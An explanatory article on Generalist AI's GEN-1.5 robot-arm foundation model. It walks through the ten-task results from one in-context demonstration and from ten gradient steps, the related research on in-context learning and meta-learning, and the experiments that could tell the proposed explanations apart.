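# GEN-1.5's ten-task results: 59% success from one demonstration, 83% after ten gradient steps

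## What GEN-1.5 is and what the evaluation reported

GEN-1.5 is a neural network that controls robot arms. The robotics company Generalist AI announced it in August 2026, along with results from a test on ten short manual tasks, including twisting the lid off a glass jar and unzipping a pencil pouch. Given a single recorded example of a task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the robot completed the task 59% of the time on average. The average was 83% after extra training on about five minutes of recorded examples per task. This training consisted of only ten updates to the network's weights, the numbers that determine which movement it produces for a given camera image.

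| | One example, no training | Ten weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Data per task | one example of 3 to 12 seconds | about 5 minutes (roughly 50 examples) |
| Number of weight updates | 0 | 10 |
| Mean success over ten tasks | 59% | 83% |
| Stated standard deviation | ±10% | ±9% |

All of these numbers come from Generalist's own announcement, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*. The average failure rate was 41% with one demonstration and 17% after ten gradient steps. The second condition changed the model's weights and also gave it more data, since five minutes of recordings is between 25 and 100 times as much material as one demonstration.

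Generalist describes the tasks as simple and the success rates as modest. The company was surprised that the network could learn a task from one demonstration at all, since nobody had trained it to do so.

### The company and the model

According to The Robot Report (2026), Pete Florence and Andy Zeng, who had worked on robotics at Google DeepMind, founded Generalist AI in 2024 with Andrew Barry, who had worked at Boston Dynamics. The company raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026).

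Its product is a robot foundation model, a large neural network that is first trained on many kinds of physical activity and that engineers can then adapt to particular robot tasks. GEN-1.5 takes in video, other sensor readings, language, and the robot's joint state, meaning the current position of its arms and grippers. It outputs movement trajectories at 100 Hz, or 100 points per second of motion.

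The model receives new video while the arm moves and revises the path in response, which roboticists call closed-loop control. If the jar slides a centimetre to the left as the gripper touches it, a machine that replays a fixed path will close on empty air. With closed-loop control, the model receives images of the jar in its new place and can steer the gripper after it.

GEN-1.5 is the third model in a series, and Generalist has said more about the first two than about this one. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, put the first model's training data at 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026, when GEN-1 came out, the total had passed half a million hours. Generalist collected this data with low-cost devices that people wear while they work,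 and used no robot data in the initial training of either GEN-0 or GEN-1. Most earlier robot foundation models instead started from a network already trained on images and text, and added robot skills on top.

Model size also mattered in the GEN-0 experiments. A network with one billion weights soon stopped benefiting from additional data, while networks with six and seven billion kept improving. Generalist has not disclosed how large GEN-1.5 is or how many hours of data it was trained on, as Li (2026) points out in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark.

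### Teaching a robot to open a jar

A video in Generalist's announcement shows the robot twisting the lid off a glass jar. This section uses that task to explain the remaining terms.

It begins with a demonstration, a recording of the task being done once. A person twists the lid off the jar with a pair of handheld grippers, simple pincers much like the robot's. The recording holds the sensor data from those few seconds and the movements of the grippers. An ordinary video would show the scene but wouldn't record the movements in a form a robot could use. The robot can also supply demonstrations, because a recording of one of its own attempts contains the same two kinds of data.

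A rollout is one attempt at a task by the robot, with the model in control. The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task, so if it opened a jar in seven of ten rollouts, the rate would be 70%. The 59% and 83% in the table are averages of these rates over ten tasks.

Before anyone shows the model this jar, it goes through pretraining, the initial training on broad data that takes up nearly all of the time and computing power. Generalist pretrained GEN-1.5 on stretches of continuous activity drawn at random from its recordings of homes, factories and other places. The company tracks progress by next-action prediction error. The model receives sensor recordings up to some moment and predicts the next movement, and the software measures how far the prediction is from what the person did. For GEN-0 the measure was the squared distance between the two. The model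 gets better at continuing whatever physical activity is under way, with no special focus on the jar, and learns a good deal about how objects behave when gripped, pushed or turned.

From here there are two ways to get the robot to open the jar, and they correspond to the two columns of the table.

One way uses the context window, the stretch of recent input that the model can consider when it chooses its next action. GEN-1.5's window is 30 seconds long and normally holds the robot's own latest observations. To teach the jar task, an operator places the demonstration in the window, where it takes up 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot's live observations fill the remaining 18 to 27. The model then produces movements that fit everything in the window, and if the attempt succeeds, those movements take the lid off the jar. This is in-context learning, doing a new task from examples in the context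 window while the weights stay unchanged. Generalist calls a demonstration used this way a physical prompt, by analogy with the text prompt typed into a chatbot.

Because the weights stay the same, the model retains nothing about the jar once the demonstration is removed from the context window. Harvey (2026) notes in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* that the one-demonstration result is not persistent learning and that the condition with weight updates comes closer to it.

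The other way changes the weights. An engineer collects about fifty demonstrations of jar-opening, which at five minutes in total works out at some six seconds each. The training software picks a batch of moments from these recordings, has the model predict the movement at each one, and measures the error against what the person did. It then calculates the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the direction and the rate at which the error would rise if that weight increased. Moving every weight a little in the opposite direction makes the error smaller. In its plainest form the rule is:

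new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient of the error)

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far the weights move. Each application of the rule is one gradient step. Ten steps change the pretrained model slightly, making it more likely to succeed at opening jars. Adapting a pretrained model to a task with further gradient steps is called fine-tuning. What a fine-tuned model has learned about the jar is stored in its weights, so it can attempt the task without a demonstration in its context window.

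One-shot learning means learning from a single example and few-shot learning means learning from a small number of them, but neither term specifies whether the model's weights change. In Generalist's announcement, "one-shot" refers to the 59% result, which involved no weight updates, and "few-shot" refers to the 83% result, which involved ten. A reader who misses this can easily assume that the 83% came from putting a few more examples in the context window. SiliconANGLE's *Robotics AI startup Generalist reportedly raises $200M* (2026) can give that impression, because it attributes the rise to 83% to "a few additional examples" and doesn't mention the training. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use such a robot, since placing a recording in the window takes moments and no engineering, while the few-shot method requires someone to gather fifty demonstrations and run a short training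 job.

### From hundreds of gradient steps to none

Generalist had been following a trend in which models with more pretraining needed less teaching afterwards, and had not set out to build a robot that learns from one demonstration.

The evidence for that trend goes back to GEN-0. The team took copies of the model that had pretrained on different amounts of data, fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, and compared the results. More pretraining data led to lower prediction error on all 16. Generalist found that the relationship followed a power law:

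L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

Here D is the amount of pretraining data, L is the error that remains after fine-tuning, and Dc and α are constants the team fitted from measurements. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, that reduction would be about 7%. A lower prediction error does not guarantee that a robot will succeed more often, so the company also compared the models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. Success rates also rose with pretraining data, after fine-tuning on only 5.6 hours of task-specific recordings.

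GEN-1 reached 99% success on several simple tasks with about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist reported that in some tests it matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data and a tenth of the fine-tuning steps.

Pretraining of GEN-1.5 began alongside that work and had run for more than eight months by August 2026. Generalist says it kept the process going because every measure it tracked continued to improve as the team added data and changed the architecture and algorithms. The model's error in predicting the next action fell across three phases of training, as measured on a validation set of recordings kept out of training.

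Meanwhile, the team began testing how little fine-tuning a new task required. Earlier robot models had typically needed tens of thousands of gradient steps. GEN-1.5 could learn a new task in hundreds of steps, later in tens, and eventually in a single step on one minute of data. The researchers then tried using no gradient steps.

Going from one gradient step to none is a bigger change than the earlier reductions, because it tests a different ability. Even a single step puts information about the jar into the model's weights. With no steps, the weights contain nothing about this particular task, so the researchers put the demonstration in the context window and the model had to learn from it there. GEN-1.5 had some of both abilities, though a model could in principle be very good at fine-tuning in one step and hopeless at learning from its context.

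Task data fell from 5.6 hours for GEN-0 to one hour for GEN-1, then to five minutes or a few seconds for GEN-1.5. Some of this drop reflects better pretraining, as one would expect from the GEN-0 experiments, but the tasks also changed. GEN-1's hour of data went into jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones into cases, which involve more stages than twisting off a lid, and the aim was near-perfect reliability. GEN-1's 99% with an hour of data is therefore not directly comparable to GEN-1.5's 83% with five minutes of data on easier tasks.

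### Who can use the model and check the results

Outsiders cannot confirm the 59% and 83% figures from what Generalist has published. Li observes that all the central figures come from the company, which has not released a paper, the model's size or enough detail about the training for others to reproduce it. Press reports do not add independent evidence. IoT Tech News (2026), for example, gives the same two averages and attributes them to Generalist.

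When the results came out, outsiders could not test the finished model either, though that would have been a simpler check than rebuilding it. Generalist released no weights and no programming interface for sending the model a task and getting movements back. Anyone who wanted to use GEN-1.5 had to arrange a partnership with the company, much as GEN-1 had gone only to early-access partners in April.

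By mid-November 2026, Generalist had begun to widen access to GEN-1.5, still its newest model, by inviting people to join a waitlist. A customer who gets access could try the model on a robot with a jar in front of it, but repeating the evaluation would require the same ten tasks, comparable objects and starting positions, and the same rule for what counts as a success.

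## Learning from one demonstration without changing the model

To set up the 59% condition, an operator selects a demonstration in a drag-and-drop interface and places it in the model's context window. The robot can then start the task immediately. In a live recording that Generalist published, the operator uses this method to teach the robot first to unzip a pencil pouch, then to take money out of it.

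The demonstration stays in the window while the robot works. In the rest of the window, new camera images and sensor readings replace the oldest ones.

### How the 30 seconds divide up

Generalist doesn't specify the rate at which the recordings store movements, but at the 100 points per second that GEN-1.5 produces, a 3-second demonstration would contain 300 samples and a 12-second one 1,200. The longer demonstration can show more, but it shortens the robot's memory of its own attempt from 27 seconds to 18. If a stiff lid takes 40 seconds to come off, the first 13 seconds of the attempt will have left the window by the end with the short demonstration, and the first 22 with the long one. The robot could then retry a grip that had already failed, because the failure is no longer in the window.

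The window also limits how much demonstration a prompt can include. The 83% result used five minutes of demonstrations, which is ten times the length of the window and therefore too long to fit in a prompt. Two 12-second demonstrations do fit, with 6 seconds to spare. On its blog index, Generalist advertises learning from "as little as 12 seconds" of data, but the prompts in the announcement range from 3 to 12 seconds.

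### Human or robot recordings

One example in the announcement, putting a marker into a cup, used a human demonstration, but Generalist hasn't said whether the prompts in the ten-task test came from people or from the robot.

The 59% success rate would be a stronger and more useful result if the demonstrations were human recordings rather than robot rollouts. A person can record a demonstration in seconds, but the recording shows human arms holding the grippers. A robot rollout matches the live scene more closely because it shows the same arms that will do the task. But someone must first make the robot do the task by other means, which removes much of the convenience.

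It is also unclear whether GEN-1.5's pretraining data included any robot data. GEN-0's and GEN-1's did not, but for GEN-1.5 Generalist rules out only simulation data. Generalist pointed out in April that when GEN-1 adapted to a new task, it was also adapting to the robot's body for the first time. It did both with about an hour of robot data.

One-shot learning has no such adaptation stage, and the model's weights don't change. If GEN-1.5's pretraining also included no robot data, the model was controlling arms it had never trained on. In that case, a human demonstration would even have been closer to its training data than the live view of the robot. The 59% success rate is easier to explain if the pretraining did include robot recordings.

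### What the model has to work out

Suppose the marker lies to the left of the cup in the demonstration. The gripper reaches left, closes, lifts, moves right and opens. When the robot attempts the task, the marker is on the right and at a different angle.

The simplest way to use a recording is to play it back:

movement at time t = recorded movement at time t

Teaching a robot by guiding it through a movement goes back at least to the Unimate patent of 1954. Replaying the recorded movement would fail here, as with the jar that slid, because the gripper would reach left and close on nothing.

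GEN-1.5 computes its movements differently:

movement at time t = f(demonstration, live observations up to time t)

In this formula, f is the network, whose weights stay the same throughout. Both the demonstration and the marker's current position influence the movement.

To succeed, the model has to treat getting the marker into the cup as the goal, and the reach to the left as a result of where the marker happened to be. It has to find both objects in the new scene and ignore whatever else is on the table. The demonstration doesn't show how to grasp a marker lying at this angle, so that ability has to come from pretraining.

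A single demonstration leaves it unclear whether some details are part of the task. If the marker went in with its cap down, for example, the cap's direction may or may not matter. Fifty demonstrations would probably include some with the cap up, which would show that the direction didn't matter. With only one, the model has to rely on what usually mattered in its pretraining data.

Verbal instructions leave out other details too. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) gives the example of asking a robot to put away the groceries, which doesn't specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face. Generalist similarly says that showing someone exactly how to press two Lego bricks together is much easier than describing it.

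Much of the skill must already be in the model before the demonstration. Li argues that a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds cannot teach a robot to grasp and control objects from scratch, and can only show it what to do now. Generalist takes much the same view, comparing the process to reminding the model of "something it nearly knows". It is hard to judge how much the demonstration adds, because the company has published no success rates for the same tasks without one.

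### Chained, simulated and bare-hand prompts

Generalist also showed three unusual kinds of prompt. It presents them separately and gives no success rates for them, so the 59% average shouldn't be read as covering them.

In the first example, the operator put two separate demonstrations in the window, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out, with no transition between them. The robot did both tasks in one continuous sequence. It added movements that appear in neither demonstration, such as shifting its grip and recovering from errors, so it wasn't just playing back the recordings.

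Generalist suggests that people could eventually build longer jobs from a library of short prompts. The current context window would quickly limit this. Two demonstrations take up 6 to 24 seconds of it, and three 12-second demonstrations would leave no room for live observations.

Another prompt came from a simulator, where the demonstrator can be a scripted program, a software agent that learned by trial and error, or a person steering a simulated robot. The real robot then performed the task, although pretraining had included no simulated images or physics. According to Generalist, the behaviour carried over to different robot hands and to objects of new sizes in new positions.

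Engineers have long trained robot models in simulation and then run them on real machines, but they normally train the model on the task it will perform. GEN-1.5 had no training on this task, either in simulation or on a real robot. Generalist says people no longer need to collect demonstrations physically for "a subset of tasks", but doesn't say how large the subset is.

In the third kind of prompt, a person does the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and "in some cases" the robot can repeat it immediately afterwards. This is less like playback than the other examples, because the recording contains no gripper movements to copy. The model has to translate the sight of fingers turning a lid into a movement that a two-pronged gripper can make. Generalist doesn't say how often this fails, so the example shows only that it is possible.

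### Why the result surprised Generalist

In the continuous stretches of activity used to pretrain GEN-1.5, each moment followed directly from the one before, with the same hands in the same place.

A physical prompt creates such a jump. The demonstration ends with the lid off the jar, but immediately afterward the lid is back on, the jar may be somewhere else, and robot arms may have replaced the person's. A model that had learned only to continue smooth motion might have acted as if the jar were already open, or produced movements that fitted neither scene.

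Researchers who want in-context learning usually train a model for it. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) introduced a robot model with a dataset and a training method meant to encourage the ability. According to *Introducing S1*, Skild AI pretrained its rival robot model on data in which a demonstration in the context window was the only indication of the task. The demonstration could come from a different scene or a different body, so the model had to handle those differences throughout its training.

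Generalist built no special system for packing examples into the window and didn't change the network's architecture to encourage in-context learning. It also didn't use meta-learning, which means training a model on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. The team also didn't add the ten tasks to the pretraining data, though the data may have included similar activities.

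Paxton writes that in-context learning doesn't seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it. GEN-1.5 would be an exception, but Generalist claims only that it didn't train for the ability *explicitly*. The recordings may have trained the model to use earlier examples without anyone intending it, and both of Generalist's explanations are versions of this idea.

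### Bursty data and rare activities

Generalist's first suggestion draws on research into why language models can learn from examples in a prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues changed the training data and observed whether this ability appeared in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022).

They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on images of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by one more character whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the label. In some sequences, the final character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could also get the label from those earlier examples. The researchers called these sequences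 "bursty" because the same character appeared in a cluster.

They then tested the networks on characters that had never appeared in training. Each test sequence showed four examples of one new character and four of another, with randomly assigned labels. Labels memorized in training couldn't help, so a network could beat the 50% chance level only by using the examples in the sequence.

Networks got better at this test when more of their training sequences were bursty and when the number of different characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Both conditions were necessary. Memorising many rare characters is slow, and looking back through the sequence helps when characters come in clusters. The type of network also mattered, since recurrent networks, an older design, never beat chance on the same kind of data.

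Generalist also mentions Zipfian structure, a pattern in which a few items are very common and most are rare. The frequency of an item depends on its rank:

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

With α = 1, the second most common item appears half as often as the most common one, and the 100th most common appears 1/100 as often. Word frequencies in many languages come close to this.

The effect of this pattern was more complicated than Generalist's brief mention implies, because making the data more skewed weakened in-context learning. With no skew, the networks learned from context but didn't memorise the characters. With a large skew, they memorised the common characters and stopped using the context. Around α = 1, they memorised characters and also learned from context. A robot needs both abilities, since it has to remember how to grasp things while taking the particular task from the prompt.

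Physical work could plausibly have the same structure. Someone making jam opens one jar after another and then none for weeks. People pick things up and put them down all day, but rarely unzip a pencil pouch. Generalist says its data "may exhibit" these properties, but has published no measurements of them. Its language search over 1,891,392 scenes, which it used to look for pretraining activities similar to one of its tasks, could help measure them.

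Bursty data could explain why GEN-1.5 uses earlier events in its window, but it doesn't explain how the model handles a sudden cut when its training data had none. In the character experiments, training and test sequences were both series of separate images, so the networks had been trained on jumps from one image to the next.

Chan and colleagues also found that in-context learning could fade as training went on and the networks came to rely more on memory. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites later work on the "transient nature" of the ability and on how it depends on the variety of training tasks. Generalist has published no one-shot success rates from earlier stages of GEN-1.5's pretraining, so it is unclear whether one-shot success was still rising when pretraining ended.

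### Repeated cycles of work

The other suggestion is that the model learned from repetition. Much physical work consists of short cycles, such as a packer filling one box after another. If each cycle takes between 3 and 12 seconds, a 30-second window holds between two and ten of them.

In pretraining, the model has to predict the packer's next movement. When a new box arrives, the best clue is what the packer did with the last one. Because the new box sits at a slightly different angle, the model predicts better if it adjusts the previous movements to the new box than if it copies them exactly. A physical prompt also requires the model to adapt an earlier example.

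Generalist compares this to the way language models continue patterns. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) found that language models could complete complex sequences of symbols, including ones generated by artificial grammars, without extra training. The models kept some of this ability even when the symbols were replaced with random ones from their vocabulary, so they were evidently picking up the structure of a sequence as well as its familiar content. Something similar might help GEN-1.5 use a simulated prompt, where the images look unfamiliar but the sequence of actions is the same.

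Repetition deals with the time jump a little better than bursty data does. At the end of each cycle the scene returns to roughly its starting state, with an empty box in place of the full one, so the model has seen many finished tasks followed by a fresh start. But in its training data the change was gradual, and the hands and surroundings stayed the same.

According to Li, Jim Fan also thinks repetition is probably important. Fan leads robotics research at Nvidia, an investor in Generalist. He also points to the mistakes that people make and correct as they work. If nobody edits these out, the model learns from slips followed by recoveries, which may be why the robot can recover from its own slips. This ability would help the robot finish a task, but wouldn't by itself explain how the model learns from the prompt which task to do.

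### An experiment to separate the explanations

The two explanations overlap, because a worker who packs five boxes in a row produces both a repeated cycle and a burst of boxes. Finding that GEN-1.5's training data is full of repetition would therefore support both explanations.

They differ over which feature of the data is essential. A test could follow the method of the character experiments and train several models from scratch on deliberately altered recordings. Three versions would be enough to start with:

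| Training data | Back-to-back repeats of an action | Range of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Yes | Wide, many of them rare |
| Repeats removed | No, but the same objects still recur close together | Wide, many of them rare |
| Variety removed | Yes | Narrow, all of them common |

In the second version, a span might show someone opening a jar, filling it and wiping it, but never opening two jars in a row. The jar would still appear in a burst, but the model would have no repeated cycle of actions to continue. All three models would be the same size and train on the same number of hours of data, and the researchers would give each one the same demonstrations of tasks absent from all three training sets.

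If one-shot success fell sharply when the repeats were removed but not when the variety was, that would favour the repeated-cycles explanation. The opposite result would favour the explanation based on bursty data with many rare activities. If one-shot learning failed in both altered versions, that would mean the model needs both repetition and variety.

A model trained on fewer kinds of activity might fail simply because it is worse at handling objects, regardless of what it had learned from the prompt. The researchers would have to rule this out, and fine-tuning all three models on the same tasks would help. If the models performed equally well after fine-tuning but differently with a single demonstration, the difference would more likely come from their ability to learn from context.

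Generalist has not reported an experiment like this, and it would take a lot of compute, since the ability might appear only in large models after long training. A study using the finished GEN-1.5 would take less. The company could estimate how often people in its recordings repeat each test task back to back, and how rare the task is overall, then see which better predicts one-shot success. It would need far more than ten tasks, because objects such as a zip and a jar lid also differ in how hard they are to handle.

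## Learning from ten gradient steps

In the 83% condition, GEN-1.5 is trained briefly on each task before the robot attempts it. Each training run starts from the same pretrained model, so the ten tasks produce ten slightly different sets of weights. The robot can then work without a demonstration in the context window, so all 30 seconds of context can be used for live observations.

### The training procedure

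For each task, Generalist used about fifty demonstrations with a total length of five minutes. The training software samples sequences from these recordings and updates the weights ten times:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ; Bₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, 9

This is the update rule from the jar example, written in symbols. θ is all the model's weights, so θ₀ is the pretrained model and θ₁₀ is the model that controls the robot in the test. Bₖ is the batch of sequences sampled for step k, L is the prediction error on that batch, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate. The software recalculates the gradient at every step because the updated model makes different errors.

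Generalist kept the learning rate and other settings close to those of pretraining. It didn't tune the procedure for such short runs, so ten steps may be able to achieve more than 83% success. In its single-step experiments, larger batches and higher learning rates improved performance.

The company hasn't published the batch size, so it's hard to tell from the number of steps how much training took place. If each batch held 64 sequences of 30 seconds, one step would process 32 minutes of recordings, and ten steps would go through the five-minute set 64 times.

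Even so, ten steps is a very short training run by the field's standards. In *RoboTTT*, Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model for 20,000 steps on each of three assembly tasks, with five to eight hours of robot data per task. Those tasks were much harder than opening a jar, and the longest took about five minutes.

### One step on one minute of data

Generalist also tried a single gradient step on sequences from one minute of recordings, which IoT Tech News equates to roughly ten demonstrations. The robot then succeeded 66.5% of the time on one task held out of the training data.

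The 66.5% result comes from one task, which Generalist doesn't name, while 59% and 83% are averages over ten tasks, so it can't be ranked against them. If the task is easy and a prompted robot succeeds at it 80% of the time, the gradient step did worse than prompting, but if it is hard and prompting works 30% of the time, the step did much better. A ranking would need success rates for the same task under all three conditions.

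Generalist mentions one comparison on equal data. It says prompting did better in some cases than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstrations, but it doesn't say how many cases there were, which tasks they involved or how large the difference was.

This may be because a few small steps only partly adapt the weights to the task, whereas a prompted model has the full demonstration available every time it generates a movement.

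### What a 0.15% change in the weights shows

Ten gradient steps on held-out tasks changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly reconfigures knowledge the model already has rather than building new representations.

That reading may well be right, since five minutes of recordings is very little from which to learn grasping from scratch. But the percentage is weak evidence for it. Adding up the ten updates gives:

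θ₁₀ − θ₀ = −η (g₀ + g₁ + … + g₉)

where gₖ is the gradient at step k. With a small learning rate and only ten terms, the total change will normally be small whatever the model learns. Suppose a weight has a value of 0.02 and each step moves it by 0.000003. Ten steps in the same direction would change it by 0.15%. A poorly pretrained network could go through the same procedure, change by a similar percentage and still be unable to open a jar.

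A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on the output. For example, one unit of a network might receive 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, multiply each by a weight of size 0.02, and add the results. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum typically has a size of about 2. Changing every weight by 0.15% in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 0.3, or 15% of its typical size, because the small changes all add together. A large network has many layers of such units, and the gradient gives the combination of weight changes that work together to reduce the error.

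The change in the robot's behaviour would be more informative, but measuring it requires the pretrained model's success rate with no demonstration and no extra training, which Generalist hasn't published.

Experiments on other models show how much this baseline matters. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested two pretrained robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on unseen tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded 26.7% of the time and GR00T 3.8%. After fine-tuning on one demonstration per task, their average success rates were almost the same, at 41.7% and 40.7%. Fine-tuning therefore added 15 points for π0.5 and 37 for GR00T.

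Generalist could test its interpretation more directly by training earlier pretraining checkpoints of GEN-1.5 for the same ten steps. If success after those steps rose steadily with the amount of pretraining while the weights changed by about the same amount, that would be good evidence that most of the skill comes from pretraining.

The company also published a diagram in which training on each task moves the pretrained model's weights in a different direction. This is some evidence that the ten steps don't mainly teach something common to all the tasks, such as how to control this particular robot, because that should move the weights in similar directions. But the random choice of sequences also affects the direction. Training twice on the same task, with different demonstrations each time, would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

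### Test-time training and meta-learning

Generalist suggests that "test-time training" may describe the procedure better than "fine-tuning". In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues define the term as temporarily updating a model's weights while the model is in use. Their software built a small training set from a handful of solved examples of a puzzle, took some gradient steps on a language model and then had the updated model solve a new puzzle of the same kind.

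GEN-1.5's procedure also uses little data, takes few steps and produces separate weights for each task. But the timing differs, because someone has to record fifty demonstrations in advance and the weights stop changing before the robot starts.

Other robot models keep learning while they act. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a model that predicts what its camera will see a few moments later. The method compares the prediction with the real image and updates part of the model to reduce the difference, so it needs no new demonstrations.

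RoboTTT has small networks inside the main model whose weights, called fast weights, change at every moment of the task:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(f(Kₜ; Wₜ₋₁), Vₜ)

W stands for the fast weights and f for the small network they define. Kₜ and Vₜ are two numerical encodings of the robot's input at time t. Learning to predict Vₜ from Kₜ stores a compressed record of recent events in W, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Gradient steps thus partly fill the role of the context window in GEN-1.5. When Jiang and colleagues showed the model one video of a person assembling a circuit in a new configuration, the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 trials.

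RoboTTT learns its initial fast weights through meta-learning. An influential version comes from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. Their method looks for the starting weights θ that minimise:

Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ))

The expression in brackets is the weights after one gradient step on task i, with α as the learning rate. Lᵢ measures the error after that step, and the sum runs over many training tasks. The method therefore selects starting weights from which one step leads to a good result, even if the model performs badly before the step. Calculating how θ affects the error after the step requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes extra computation.

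GEN-1.5's pretraining reduced the model's prediction errors directly, without simulating any later fine-tuning. The ability to learn in a few gradient steps came as a by-product.

Generalist writes that, as far as it knows, nobody had previously observed a model learning skills in so few gradient steps. But in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017) used meta-learning to train a real robot arm that could then learn from one demonstration and five gradient steps. The arm placed an object into the correct container in 90% of 72 trials, using objects that were absent from its training.

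That robot had a much narrower job than GEN-1.5. It was already holding the object and only had to find the right container out of three, after which a preprogrammed command opened the gripper. It had also trained on about 1,300 demonstrations of the same kind of task. GEN-1.5 is new in that it learns a range of tasks in a few gradient steps without any training aimed at fast adaptation.

### Two meanings of "few-shot"

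In meta-learning research, few-shot learning often includes taking gradient steps on the examples, as in the 2017 work on fast adaptation. Generalist uses the term this way.

Many readers will know a different meaning of "few-shot" from GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used the term for placing examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, without updating the model's weights. It used "fine-tuning" for updating the weights by training on a task. By these definitions, 83% is a fine-tuning result from an unusually small dataset, and Generalist has published no few-shot success rate for GEN-1.5. Such a rate would require several demonstrations of the same task in the context window.

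The announcement adds to the risk of confusion. Its title, which calls embodied foundation models "One-Shot Learners", echoes the GPT-3 paper's title, and its text cites GPT-3's few-shot scores as a precedent.

The two methods also differ in practice. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* that where a system stores information about a task affects how hard it is to acquire, how long it lasts and what happens to it after a reset. A fine-tuned GEN-1.5 can still open jars after a restart, for example, but someone has to store its modified weights and load the right set for each task.

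### What explains the 24-point gap

Success was 24 percentage points higher after ten gradient steps than when the model was prompted with one demonstration. The gradient steps changed the model's weights and used about fifty demonstrations instead of one, so the published averages don't show how much each difference contributed.

Five minutes of recordings don't fit in GEN-1.5's context window, so for now, updating the weights is the only way it can use that much data about a task.

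Someone deciding whether to record fifty demonstrations may only care about the combined gain, but developers have more reason to care whether it comes from the extra data or from changing the weights. A model with a longer context window might get much of the gain from prompting alone if most of it comes from the data, but the longer window would help less if it comes from the weight changes.

The 2017 robot study included a fuller comparison. In simulated tests of pushing an object to a target, the researchers varied both the number of demonstrations and how the network used them. The table shows their results beside Generalist's.

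| | One demonstration | More demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, demonstrations in context | 59% | not reported |
| GEN-1.5, ten gradient steps | not reported | 83% (about 50) |
| Finn and colleagues, demonstrations as input | 78.4% | 83.1% (5) |
| Finn and colleagues, one gradient step | 85.8% | 88.8% (5) |

Finn and colleagues' results of 78.4% and 88.8% differ by about 10 points, and their other two results help explain the gap. Switching to a gradient step added about 7 points with one demonstration, and four more demonstrations then added about 3. Part of the 7 points may come from network design, because the network that took demonstrations as input was designed differently.

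More data can also produce a large gain without weight updates. Xu and colleagues controlled a simulated robot with a network that had learned to predict missing values in tables of numbers and had never trained on robot data. They turned each moment of a demonstration into a table row describing the scene and the movement that followed. Given the live scene as a new row, the network predicted the movement. Average success on LIBERO rose from 62.7% with one demonstration to 81.3% with five, a gain of 18.6 points, which is not far short of GEN-1.5's 24.

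Weight updates can also help when the data stay the same. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the language model used by Akyürek and colleagues scored 40.9% with no examples and 50.5% with ten examples in its prompt. After training on the same ten examples, it scored 57.8%. Either cause could therefore explain a substantial part of GEN-1.5's gap, but none of these systems is similar enough to GEN-1.5 to estimate how much.

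Comparisons using one demonstration give mixed results. In *ContextFlow*, Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that their model, with a demonstration in context, matched a version of the π0 robot model fine-tuned for the test tasks. Xu and colleagues later tested ContextFlow against a fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to π0, giving each model one demonstration per task. On tasks that varied the object, ContextFlow succeeded 73.6% of the time and π0.5 23.8%. On tasks that varied the spatial arrangement, ContextFlow succeeded 4.7% of the time and π0.5 56.9%. GEN-1.5's ten-task average could hide a similar split.

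Skild AI measured how many fine-tuning demonstrations it takes to match one demonstration in the prompt. Its S1 model reached 66% on unseen tasks from one demonstration in context. The company fine-tuned a separate model, which takes instructions in words, on between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations. That model needed roughly 380 to reach 66%, and reached 86% with 2,000.

GEN-1.5 did better with about 50 fine-tuning demonstrations than with one prompt, which suggests that the two methods compare very differently in GEN-1.5 and S1. GEN-1.5 may be unusually quick to fine-tune, or S1 may be better at using prompts, since Skild trained it to do so. Skild also tested S1 differently, scoring individual steps of each task and having people help the robot recover after failures.

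Generalist could separate the effect of the extra data from that of the weight updates by running ten gradient steps on the single demonstration it uses as a prompt. A success rate near 59% would suggest that the extra data explain most of the gap, and a rate near 83% would suggest that the weight updates do. The rate could also fall below 59%, since a model trained on one demonstration might learn to reach left only because the marker was on the left.

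The company could also put several demonstrations of the same task in the context window. Four 3-second demonstrations would take up 12 seconds, the same as the longest single prompt in the announcement, and leave 18 seconds for live observations. If success rose as demonstrations increased from one to four, the extra demonstrations would be helping without any change to the weights.
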